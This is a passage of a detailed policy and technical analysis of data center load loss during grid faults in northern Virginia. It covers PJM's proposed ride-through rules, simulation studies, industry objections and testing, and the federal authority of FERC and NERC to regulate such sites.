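The last two rows assume that every site saw voltage below 0.35 per unit, which is unlikely across two clusters of data centers, so the true figure would probably have been closer to the first row. Demand could have dropped much further, but only for about two seconds after each sag. If PJM is right that high voltage caused the second loss, of 1,099 MW, most of that loss would probably not have happened either.

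It is harder to tell whether the rules would have covered the sites, because PJM's and Dominion's presentations don't name them or give their sizes and connection voltages. If 14% of the load was uncovered, the same share of national data center load that falls outside NERC's similar thresholds, about 540 MW could have left the grid without breaking the rules. The uncovered share could be much larger if PJM's wording excludes sites on distribution lines.

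The timing of the event suggests that much of the equipment could already stay connected through a voltage sag. Dominion recorded the first large loss of load only after the third sag, and most of the rise in PJM's exports came after the first two. Dominion's log lists three capacitor banks one second after the original fault but doesn't show whether they switched on or off. If they switched off because of high voltage, some load may have disconnected briefly and then reconnected.

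This pattern fits event counters set to three sags. If counters caused most of the first loss, disabling them might have prevented much of the event without new equipment. But neither company has published the sites' settings, and measurement delays could explain part of the gap.

### What simulations show

In a 2026 study, engineers from PJM and the equipment maker S&C Electric simulated a more heavily loaded grid. They used a summer peak case for all of PJM and focused on a zone with about 31 GW of demand. Data centers accounted for about 15 GW of this, with 10 GW for computing and 5 GW for cooling and lighting. For comparison, demand in Dominion's area reached a record 25.2 GW in July 2026.

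The engineers chose the single-phase and three-phase faults most likely to destabilize the grid. Protective equipment cleared the faults in 75 to 92 milliseconds when it worked normally and in 175 to 192 milliseconds when it was slow. The engineers then varied how the computing load behaved:

| Case | Computing load disconnects | Return to the grid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No return | At or below 0.8 per unit | None | 6 to 10 GW lost; some faults made generators unstable |
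| Slow return | Below 0.8 or above 1.1 per unit | 4-second wait, then a 10-second increase | Some load disconnected again; a generator became unstable |
| Faster return | Below 0.8 or above 1.1 per unit | Increase shortened to 5 seconds | Load returned; the same generator stayed stable |

An unstable generator falls out of step with the rest of the network and has to disconnect. In the case with no return, frequency rose at about 0.24 Hz per second over the first half second, so it rose about 0.12 Hz in that time, more than the entire rise on July 22.

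The slow return failed in a way that resembles PJM's account of what happened in July. While much of the load was still off the grid, voltage rose above 1.1 per unit and the returning load disconnected again. A faster return shortened the period of surplus reactive power and kept the voltage below that threshold.

These results support PJM's decision to require 90% recovery within two seconds, which is faster than any recovery the engineers tested. They also call for caution about the draft's exception, which allows slower recovery where studies show that the grid needs it, because the slower recovery was the dangerous one in this study.

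But none of the cases applied PJM's proposed envelope, so the study is better evidence of what could happen without rules than of how well these rules would work. It also pessimistically assumes that all computing load disconnects as soon as voltage falls to 0.8 per unit. Many real sites tolerate deeper sags, at least for a few cycles.

For the two cases in which the load returned, the engineers used a model called PERC1, short for "power electronic reconnecting and ceasing". Its developers adapted it from a model of electric vehicle chargers, which also draw power through electronics. PERC1 represents a load that stops drawing power when voltage or frequency crosses a threshold, waits, and then returns gradually. For the first case, the engineers used the older composite load model, which could not represent a gradual return.

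The study did not model UPS units, batteries or backup generators as separate equipment, so in the model the load disappears and comes back. The engineers' description of PERC1 does not mention event counters, and their plots cover only 20 seconds, a quarter of the length of the July reclosing sequence. Planning programs of this kind also normally reduce the three phases to a single voltage, so they cannot show how a fault between two phases affects a UPS that monitors each phase separately.

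The engineers recommended checking data center models against measurements from real events. PJM could do this with the July 22 event by simulating the full sequence twice, once with the sites' actual settings and once with its proposed limits. This would test PJM's claim directly, if the site owners disclosed their settings.

### What owners and utilities could change

Some of the necessary changes involve only settings, while others need new equipment:

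| Problem | Possible change in settings | When new equipment may be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| A counter moves the site to backup power | Disable it or allow more sags | The batteries cannot carry repeated sags |
| The UPS returns too slowly | Shorten the wait and the gradual increase in current | The rectifier cannot increase its current fast enough |
| The UPS moves all load to batteries in a moderate sag | Lower the threshold or update the control software | The UPS cannot share the load between the grid and its batteries |
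| Cooling trips | Adjust the motor drives | Chillers need a backup supply or a faster restart |
| Servers have no UPS | Few options | The site needs batteries in its racks or at its grid connection |

Changing one device may not be enough. EPRI Journal (2026) explains that owners have to coordinate the UPS, the power supplies in the server racks, the automatic transfer switches and the backup generators. Even if the UPS rode through a voltage sag correctly, the site could still disconnect from the grid if an upstream transfer switch started the generators. Owners also have trouble choosing equipment because the terms in grid rules do not consistently correspond to manufacturers' specifications.

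Utilities could also reduce the risk by making fewer reclosing attempts. If Dominion had stopped after the first, immediate attempt in July, the data centers would have had two voltage sags instead of six, too few to trigger a three-sag counter. But lines would stay out of service longer when a temporary fault outlasts the first attempt. Static VAR compensators and faster switching of capacitor banks could limit the voltage rise after a load transfer, but they cannot prevent the transfer.

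Grid batteries can absorb some of the surplus. In comments filed with ERCOT in February 2026, the Data Center Coalition pointed to an analysis in which ERCOT gave batteries more credit for steadying frequency. As a result, ERCOT raised its system limit on load loss from 2,600 MW to 3,400 MW. The coalition argued for more solutions like this instead of requirements on data centers. Batteries would help most in Texas, where frequency is the main danger. In northern Virginia, they would have to be close to the data centers and able to absorb reactive power to limit the local voltage rise.

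Public cost estimates are vague. Data center supporters in Texas spoke of billions of dollars, but the coalition predicted "substantial re-designs" in its February comments without giving an amount. A useful estimate would separate the sites that need only new settings from those that need new UPS units, and only the owners have the information to do that.

PJM would give existing sites one year to comply. That should be enough time to change settings, but perhaps not to install new UPS units in a building that tenants are still using. Uptime Institute expects that carrying out rules like these could take about as long as writing them, which it puts at two to three years or more. PJM said in its September draft that it was exploring extensions to the deadline, but it mentioned none in its November announcement.

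### The industry's objections

Data center companies raised detailed objections to the Texas rule, and most of them apply to PJM's draft because the limits are so similar.

Their main safety concern is high voltage. In comments filed with ERCOT in March 2026, the Data Center Coalition argued that two seconds of voltage at up to 1.20 per unit could wear out power supplies early, corrupt stored data and create a fire hazard. It asked for half a second instead, and a 2% tolerance on settings. The final Texas rule requires one second, as does PJM's draft.

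A double-conversion UPS shields the servers to some extent, but the rectifier, the cooling equipment and any servers on a UPS in eco mode are exposed. The coalition cited design standards for computing and semiconductor equipment but no test results, so it is unclear how much damage one second of high voltage would do. Those on the grid side reply that every site that disconnects raises the voltage for the others.

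The coalition also wanted to let sites disconnect after 20 milliseconds when voltage falls below 0.35 per unit. It estimated that voltage at a site's grid connection would stay above that level in more than 90% of transmission faults, so the exception would rarely matter. The Virginia record suggests it could matter more often. In July 2024, voltage in the area fell as low as 0.25 per unit and each sag lasted at least 42 milliseconds, so the coalition's limit would have allowed sites that saw the deepest sags to disconnect.

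The coalition argued that event counters protect equipment when a substation transformer or cable fails close to the site. It warned that banning them could cause more transfers, because controls would have to react to single sags. It asked for an exception for counters that coordinate with the utility's reclosing, and PJM's six-sag minimum partly meets this request. A broader exception would work only if utilities shared their reclosing sequences and owners updated their counters whenever the sequences changed.

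Another objection is that many sites have batteries for only part of their load. In its February comments, the coalition said ERCOT had wrongly assumed that backup power covers whole facilities, and proposed applying the limits to only half of a site's load. If PJM had used that rule in July, about 1,900 MW could have left the grid without a violation. PJM's narrower exemption for cooling in very deep sags would keep more load on the grid, but it would not help a site whose servers have no batteries.

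Operators also worry about uptime. PJM's draft lets batteries make up whatever the grid cannot supply during a sag, so servers would not have to run on poor-quality power. The draft's fast recovery would drain the batteries less during repeated sags, but it would wear out the equipment that switches between grid and battery power faster.

According to the February comments, some of the Texas requirements were years from being achievable, and "the technology simply has not been developed yet". By November, the first facilities built to the Texas standard were about to come online, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper, the chief executive of the energy company ON.energy, has a commercial interest in such rules. If these sites perform well during real faults, that will show that new facilities can comply, but it will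 provide little evidence about retrofits.

Equipment makers may also have a market for such products beyond Texas and PJM, because grid operators in France, Ireland and Denmark have proposed ride-through rules for large loads (*Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through*, 2025).

The two sides disagree most about existing sites. The Data Center Coalition asked Texas in its *NPRR Comments* (2024) to apply any standard only to loads entering service "well into the future", because late changes to equipment add cost and delay. In August 2026, a month after Texas approved its rule, the coalition told ERCOT that its members would have to redesign facilities, and so supported a further revision request, NOGRR289.

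PJM took the opposite position at a FERC conference on October 21. Christopher Pilong, who directs operations planning at PJM, called for enforceable ride-through requirements for new and existing large loads, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). He also asked for accurate, continuously updated technical information from the operators of those loads.

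PJM's experience with wind and solar plants helps explain why it wants enforceable rules. The inverters at those plants also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and in 2019 PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for them. Power Magazine points out that the plants eventually came under mandatory standards.

The coalition also objected that ERCOT had too little evidence about how data centers in Texas perform. The objection was fair in Texas, where most of the recorded events involved cryptocurrency mines, but it is much weaker in Virginia, where data centers accounted for all the load lost in July 2024. Operators can supply much of the missing information because they have the UPS logs and settings.

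The Texas rule included several changes that the industry wanted. Besides the shorter time at high voltage, it raised the proposed cap on current from 125% to 150% of the normal maximum and the lowest ride-through frequency from 57.0 to 57.5 Hz, as the coalition had requested. PJM adopted the higher current cap in its draft but kept 57.0 Hz. The coalition had also asked ERCOT to study how 150% current would affect the grid before requiring it. PJM would benefit from such a study in northern Virginia, where many sites could draw extra current at once.

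### How to check a site before a real fault

A utility cannot lower the voltage on a 230 kV line to test how a data center responds, because that would affect every other customer nearby. Owners therefore have to combine several partial checks.

In Texas, ERCOT introduced detailed requirements for computer models to verify that computational loads can meet its limits, according to Wilson and colleagues. Engineers can cheaply simulate hundreds of faults with a model, but the results are accurate only if the model's settings are. For faults that affect the electrical phases differently, they can use electromagnetic transient models, which follow each phase through every cycle. In April, NERC's drafting team listed this kind of modeling as a possible subject for the second stage of its work.

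Physical tests can cover individual devices. A manufacturer can connect a UPS to a programmable power source, lower the voltage to 0.6 per unit for half a second, and measure how much power the UPS draws and how soon that draw recovers. The test should include six sags in 90 seconds, since a UPS can pass a single-sag test and still contain a counter that triggers on the third sag. It should also lower the voltage on one or two phases at a time, as most real faults do.

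Engineers then have to check the completed site, because its transfer switches, motor drives and UPS units may interact in ways that factory tests don't show. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* reports that NERC, in its May alert, called on utilities and grid operators to set up a commissioning process for computational loads and install fault recorders. During commissioning, engineers could compare the installed settings with the model and test the transfer controls with simulated signals.

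Small disturbances that happen anyway can serve as tests. A distant fault might lower a site's voltage to 0.85 per unit for a few cycles, and recordings from the site would show whether demand fell in proportion to the voltage and came back within two seconds. A site that fails during a shallow sag will probably fail during a deep one, so PJM could require corrections before a serious fault occurs nearby. A site that passes could still fail during a deeper sag, which can trigger different controls.

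A site that passes every test can also fall out of compliance later. A software update may restore a UPS's original settings, or a contractor may reactivate a counter. If planners judged a "qualified change" only at the grid connection, as Uptime Institute prefers, they could miss such changes until the next fault. PJM could require owners to report any change to ride-through settings.

### Risks that would remain

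Existing sites would have until at least January 2028 to comply, so July's event could happen again before then. Several other risks would remain even after they comply.

PJM's draft might not prevent a large load transfer if voltage recovers slowly after a fault. The PJM simulations used a planning criterion that accepts a fault if voltage recovers above 0.7 per unit within 2.5 seconds, but the draft would let a site disconnect after half a second below 0.80 per unit. A fault could therefore pass the planning study and still give every data center in the area permission to disconnect. California's draft avoids most of this problem by requiring sites to stay connected for three seconds or more at those voltages. PJM could either lengthen its own limits or have its planners require faster voltage recovery near data centers.

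Uptime Institute warns that when data centers return to the grid, their demand can rise above its earlier level because they need to recharge the batteries they used. PJM's draft sets a minimum of 90% for recovery but no maximum. If 4,000 MW of data centers each drew an extra 5% to recharge, the grid would have to supply 200 MW more than before the fault. Owners could avoid this by delaying the recharge for a few minutes or spreading it out.

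Fast swings in demand from AI training would also continue, at least until PJM adds ramp-rate limits. Swings that repeat at regular intervals can be worse than a single drop because they may reinforce a natural oscillation between groups of generators.

Programs that make data centers more flexible could add to this problem if their power reductions are poorly timed. PJM is working with Emerald AI and other companies on ways to reduce power use by slowing some computing jobs, and the sites under study include an Nvidia facility in Manassas, Virginia. Planned reductions can relieve a strained grid, but if many sites responded to the same signal within a second, the effect would be close to that of a load transfer. Such programs therefore need gradual or staggered reductions.

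A deliberate attack could also cause a large load transfer. PJM Inside Lines mentions coordinated, malicious acts as a continuing threat. An attacker who gained remote access to the UPS controls at several large sites could disconnect them together without any voltage sag, and ride-through settings would not prevent this. The disclosure that PJM and NERC want would also give them collections of sensitive settings to protect.

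Small sites and those on distribution lines would remain another gap, but a modest one if the large sites comply. The season could matter more, because utilities take power plants and lines out of service for maintenance in spring and fall, while data centers keep drawing nearly constant power. Hot weather during the fall maintenance season forced PJM to use emergency procedures on October 12–14, 2026. With fewer plants available to control voltage, a load transfer smaller than July's could be harder to manage.

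## Who has the authority to regulate a data center's connection

A data center usually buys its electricity at retail, and the states regulate retail sales. But when many data centers disconnect from the grid at once, they disturb an interstate network. NERC and PJM both rely on the Federal Power Act to regulate this behavior. NERC uses section 215, which deals with reliability and covers the "users" of the high-voltage grid. PJM uses sections 205 and 206, which give FERC authority over the terms of transmission service.

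### Where federal authority ends

The Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, and leaves retail sales, local distribution and power plants largely to the states. In its June order to PJM, FERC claimed exclusive authority over the terms of interstate transmission service for large loads and over practices that directly affect that service. It accepted that states would still decide which companies may sell power at retail and on what terms, and would still control the siting and construction of data centers.

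Connecting a retail customer to a transmission line does not fall clearly under either federal or state authority. According to White & Case, the Department of Energy asserted in October 2025 that FERC has jurisdiction over connecting large loads. In June, FERC made a narrower ruling that it controls how PJM and its transmission owners study requests for service, because those studies determine which grid upgrades customers pay for through transmission rates. FERC wrote that it "need not comprehensively address" its authority over other aspects of adding large loads.

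FERC has not fully explained its authority over ride-through. It listed ride-through among the operating requirements that PJM's tariff might need, but most of its legal analysis concerned studies and costs. The natural argument for its authority is that ride-through is a reasonable condition of service, because a site's behavior during a fault affects the voltage and frequency that every other transmission customer receives.

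### Whether a data center is a "user" of the grid

Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act in 2005, after the 2003 blackout. It gives FERC jurisdiction over "all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system" for reliability purposes and requires them to comply with Reliability Standards. This authority does not depend on whether a sale is wholesale or retail. It also covers cooperatives and city utilities that FERC mostly cannot regulate in other ways. In June, FERC left five of PJM's transmission owners, including East Kentucky Power Cooperative, off the list of those required to respond to its order because they are not "public utilities" under the Act. Section 215 covers all five. It also applies in Texas, where FERC has little control over rates.

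Some data center companies own a high-voltage substation and might count as owners of part of the bulk power system. For the rest, NERC's authority depends on the word "user", which the Act does not define. The argument that a data center is a user, and that NERC's standards can bind it, has four steps:

1. All users of the bulk power system must comply with the Reliability Standards that apply to them.
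2. A data center uses the system because it draws its power from high-voltage lines.
3. The Act does not limit "users" to utilities or wholesale customers.
4. Standards for data centers serve the purpose of section 215, which is to prevent instability and cascading failures.

The first step closely follows the statute. The second is easier to dispute, because almost every household also draws power that has crossed the high-voltage grid. If drawing that power is enough to make someone a "user," section 215 covers nearly everyone in the country. A narrower reading would limit "users" to companies that arrange to move power across the grid, such as utilities, generators and power traders.

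NERC responds that its risk-based approach does not necessarily extend standards to the full limit of its authority, according to Certrec's summary, *NERC Files Comments in Response to FERC's Large Loads ANOPR*. The 50 MW threshold excludes households in practice, but a court might still object that this limit comes from NERC's registry and not from the Act. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so FERC would have to persuade judges that its reading is the best one.

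Section 215 excludes local distribution facilities from the bulk power system, so the owner of a data center on a 34.5 kV distribution feeder could also argue that the site uses only the local utility's network. NERC could answer that the exclusion covers the feeder but not the data center, whose power still comes from the high-voltage grid.

The third step raises the question of whether Congress would have put retail customers under federal regulation with a single undefined word. The word "all" supports NERC. So does another part of the section, which lets states act to protect the reliability of their own electric service as long as they do nothing "inconsistent with any reliability standard". Congress evidently expected federal standards to overlap with state authority and to prevail when the two conflict.

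The load transfers in Virginia are good evidence for the fourth step. The Act defines a Reliability Standard broadly, as a requirement that provides for the reliable operation of the bulk power system. NERC's standards already cover some equipment on distribution networks, such as the relays that disconnect customers when frequency falls too low. Both points weaken the possible objection that a standard cannot cover a UPS inside a data center because the UPS is not part of the bulk power system.

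FERC did not work through these steps in its July order to NERC. It cited section 215(d)(5), which lets it order NERC to write a standard, and section 215(f), which covers changes to NERC's rules. Its practical reasons were that data centers were driving unprecedented growth in demand and that NERC had documented disturbances that computational loads had caused or worsened. Those reasons support the fourth step but not the second or third. The closest passage on the second step is a quotation in which NERC compares today's large loads with earlier, smaller loads, which it describes as "using" the bulk power system. In November 2025, NERC had asked FERC to refer in future actions to its full authority over users, owners and operators, but the order does not contain that phrase.

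The July order also gave data center companies little to challenge because, as Snell & Wilmer's *FERC Moves to Bring Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* points out, NERC's definitions and registration rules may later determine who has to comply. A company could challenge FERC's approval of those rules, or wait for NERC to register it and then appeal to NERC, FERC and finally a federal court. NERC would have the stronger case against a 300 MW site connected at 230 kV, because the statute's wording is broad and the site's effect on the grid is easy to show. A 50 MW site on a distribution feeder would be a better test case for the industry.

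### Which section PJM's filing uses

Sections 205 and 206 offer two ways to change a tariff. Under section 205, a utility or grid operator proposes a change and must show that the change is "just and reasonable" and not unduly discriminatory. The filer does not have to show that the old tariff was unreasonable or that its proposal is the best one available. Under section 206, FERC or a complainant must first show that the existing tariff is unreasonable, and FERC then sets the replacement.

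PJM's November filing is almost certainly a section 205 proposal, although its announcement did not name a section. PJM asked for an effective date 61 days after the filing, which fits section 205's 60-day notice period. FERC's June order began a section 206 case but "strongly" encouraged section 205 filings. The order gave PJM 60 days to respond and offered to pause the case for up to 90 more days while PJM prepared a section 205 filing. Together, those periods would end on Sunday, November 15, and PJM filed the next day. Egan and Choi called the planned submission a "Show Cause Filing", which is consistent with a section 205 proposal that answers FERC's order.

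The choice of section affects timing and FERC's options. A section 205 proposal normally takes effect automatically if FERC does nothing within the notice period. FERC can ask for more information, which usually restarts that period, or suspend the change for up to five months, in this case no later than June 16, 2027. It cannot substantially rewrite the proposal unless PJM agrees. In August, PJM (2026) consented to modification when it filed its plan for curtailing large loads.

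FERC could still impose terms that PJM left out, such as remote disconnection, through the section 206 case it opened in June. It would first have to finalize its preliminary finding that the tariff is unreasonable.

### What PJM can do if a data center does not comply

A tariff binds the parties that take service under it, and many data centers do not take transmission service directly. PJM therefore wrote in its September draft that the transmission customer serving a Large Computational Load "shall ensure" that the site meets the requirements. That customer may be the local utility or, in states with retail competition, a competing power supplier. Where state law or a utility's voluntary offer allows retail customers to buy transmission service separately, the tariff would directly bind a data center that did so.

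Suppose a 200 MW data center in Ohio buys power through its local utility and takes 15 seconds to return to the grid after a fault, when the rule allows two. If the site were new, PJM could refuse to approve its connection, because compliance would be a condition of connecting. PJM would have much less leverage if the site were already running. It could accuse the utility of violating the tariff, but it could hardly end the utility's transmission service, because thousands of other customers depend on it.

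The utility would then have to make the data center comply. It could use its connection agreement or a retail tariff approved by state regulators, if either lets it demand new UPS settings or disconnect the site. If neither does, the utility would need a new agreement or the state's permission. A competing supplier would have less leverage because it sells the site electricity but does not control the connection, and the site could switch suppliers when the contract ended.

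In June, FERC warned that PJM "may be unable to enforce" operating requirements without standard terms in its service agreements with transmission customers. PJM's September draft puts the duty in the tariff but does not include standard agreement terms, a penalty schedule or a procedure for disconnecting a site.

FERC's rules for data centers that share a connection with a power plant suggest what such terms could look like. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) describes an order, also issued on June 18, about customers who agree to limit how much power they take from the grid. PJM had proposed to end their special service the first time they failed to follow its instructions. FERC called for ending it after a second failure, and it required equipment that limits withdrawals because penalties alone might not be enough. Customers who take more power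 than they reserved would pay twice the normal rate for one of the new services.

That charge would not work for load transfers, because a data center that leaves the grid takes less power than it reserved. PJM would need a separate penalty, perhaps based on how many megawatts failed to return within two seconds. Even then, the transmission customer would owe the penalty and would need a contract to recover the cost from the data center.

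NERC's approach avoids this chain of contracts because NERC would register the data center's owner and operator and could penalize them directly. But its first standards contain no ride-through limits. Until NERC adds some, only PJM's rules, of the two proposals, would set such limits, and PJM would have no direct means of enforcing them against most data centers.

### Whether the October rejection threatens the ride-through rules

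On October 9, FERC rejected most of a different PJM plan for large loads. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC did so because the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory.

PJM had filed the plan under section 205 on August 13. It covered data centers and other large loads entering service after June 1, 2027, unless they arranged for enough new generating capacity to meet their needs. If PJM was about to run short of power, it would tell local utilities how many megawatts to cut, and the covered customers would have to reduce their demand before PJM called on its usual demand response programs.

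PJM expected the objection about state authority. It described the plan as "cooperative federalism" because PJM would set only the number of megawatts for each area, while utilities and states would decide how to cut load and divide the costs. It also argued that new large loads were a separate class of customer, so treating them differently was fair.

A data center company could cite the October decision, which went against PJM's curtailment plan, to challenge the ride-through rules. Both the plan and the rules single out certain large customers and work through the companies that serve them. Ride-through rules arguably intrude further on a retail customer's business, because they determine how it sets up its own equipment. The curtailment plan lost even though it gave the states a role, and PJM's September ride-through draft gives them none. The company could also claim discrimination,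 because a factory with sensitive motor drives can drop as much load as a data center but isn't subject to the rules.

The curtailment plan and the ride-through rules regulate different things. The curtailment plan would have decided which retail customers lose power in a shortage and pushed them to pay for new power plants. States traditionally regulate both retail service and generation. The ride-through rules would require a site to keep taking power it already buys, so that its equipment does not disturb the interstate grid. They would cover both existing and new sites, which makes it harder to argue that PJM is favoring older customers.

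FERC's own statements also help PJM. In a June order, FERC asked for ride-through terms and also promised not to intrude on retail service. PJM (2025) had earlier made a similar distinction in comments to FERC. It wrote that a federal process for connecting large loads "warrants further exploration", but that reliability obligations under NERC standards and PJM's tariff were "squarely within" FERC's existing jurisdiction.

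The Supreme Court's decision in *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016) partly supports both sides. The Court upheld a FERC rule on paying electricity users to reduce demand in wholesale markets, even though it affected retail customers, because the rule directly affected wholesale rates. The Court also noted that states could prevent their customers from taking part. PJM's ride-through rules would be mandatory, and states would have no similar veto.

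The October decision is therefore a warning to PJM, but it probably does not rule out a ride-through requirement. PJM has a stronger legal case if it bases the rules on electrical behavior and avoids deciding who receives retail service. Its case would be weakest if it tried to disconnect an existing site that state regulators wanted to keep running. Even if FERC rejected PJM's rules on these grounds, NERC could still pursue ride-through limits, because section 215 does not depend on FERC's authority over transmission service.

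### Limits in a manual or in the tariff

PJM's September draft put the duty to ride through faults in the tariff but left the numerical limits to Manual 14B, which PJM can change without FERC's approval.

Courts and FERC use the "rule of reason" to decide what belongs in a tariff. Under *City of Cleveland v. FERC*, a 1985 appeals court decision, a tariff must include practices that significantly affect rates or service, that the utility can realistically specify, and that are not so well understood that writing them down would be pointless. Ride-through limits appear to meet all three conditions, because a new site that does not meet the limits cannot connect, PJM can list them in a short table, and grid operators in different regions have chosen different numbers.

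PJM could respond that the limits are technical details of a duty that the tariff already contains. FERC often allows a tariff to state a duty and leave the details to other documents. In its June order on data centers that share a connection with a power plant, FERC had the tariff set the sequence in which PJM curtails customers and left the details of carrying it out to manuals and service agreements, according to National Law Review.

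The choice between the tariff and a manual also affects who has the burden of proof. To lengthen the minimum ride-through time at 0.60 per unit from half a second to three seconds, PJM would have to justify the change to FERC if the number were in the tariff, and data center companies could object before it took effect. If the number were in a manual, the companies could argue against the change in PJM's meetings, but after that they would have to file a complaint and persuade FERC that the new limit was unreasonable.

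PJM would let transmission owners set stricter limits than those in either document. A transmission owner could publish these limits in its own connection requirements, which FERC does not normally approve. The strictest limit on a data center in Loudoun County could therefore come from Dominion, without FERC having reviewed it.

FERC could solve much of this by requiring PJM to put the voltage and frequency tables in the tariff and leaving measurement methods and testing to the manual. It could also require transmission owners to publish the studies behind the stricter local limits. This would slow PJM somewhat, but it would weaken the argument that PJM had asked FERC to approve a rule without its main terms.

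### If FERC approves both proposals

At first the two sets of rules would mostly add to each other's requirements. A large data center in Ohio would have to report its UPS settings under NERC's standards and ride through faults under PJM's tariff. If it reported that it would transfer its load at a voltage of 0.75 per unit, it could meet NERC's data requirement while giving PJM evidence that it would likely violate the tariff.

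Differences would become more important once NERC sets its own ride-through limits. The NERC limits in this table are hypothetical, while the PJM limits come from the September draft:

| Possible NERC limit | PJM's draft limit | What the site would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stay connected for 1 second at 0.60 per unit | 0.5 seconds | Stay connected for 1 second |
| Recover within 3 seconds | 2 seconds | Recover within 2 seconds |
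| Keep drawing full power at 0.60 per unit | Draw no more than 150% of maximum normal current | It could not meet both limits at its maximum demand |

In the first two cases, the site can satisfy both rules by meeting the stricter one. In the third, drawing full power at 0.60 per unit voltage would require about 167% of normal current, which PJM would prohibit.

Section 215(d)(6) provides a way to resolve a conflict like this. A grid operator such as PJM keeps following its tariff until FERC finds that the tariff conflicts with a Reliability Standard and orders a change under section 206, and that change takes effect. This protects PJM, but the provision does not mention a data center owner who must meet both rules. FERC or NERC would probably have to use discretion in enforcement until FERC settled the conflict.

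PJM's draft would let transmission owners change their limits to match NERC's standards, as long as the limits don't fall below PJM's minimum. A more lenient NERC standard would therefore not automatically loosen the rules in PJM's region.

One failure could also have consequences under both sets of rules. If NERC adopted a two-second recovery limit and a data center took 15 seconds to recover, NERC could penalize the data center's owner, and PJM could pursue the transmission customer for violating the tariff. A utility's contract with the data center would need to settle who pays in that case.

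Two legal routes make regulation in PJM's region harder to overturn. If a court decided that data centers are not "users" under section 215, PJM's tariff could still require them to ride through faults. If a court threw out the tariff rules, NERC could continue to develop its own. Georgia has no regional grid operator with such a tariff, so if NERC lost in court, the matter would be left to utilities and state regulators there, unless FERC acted in its open rulemaking.
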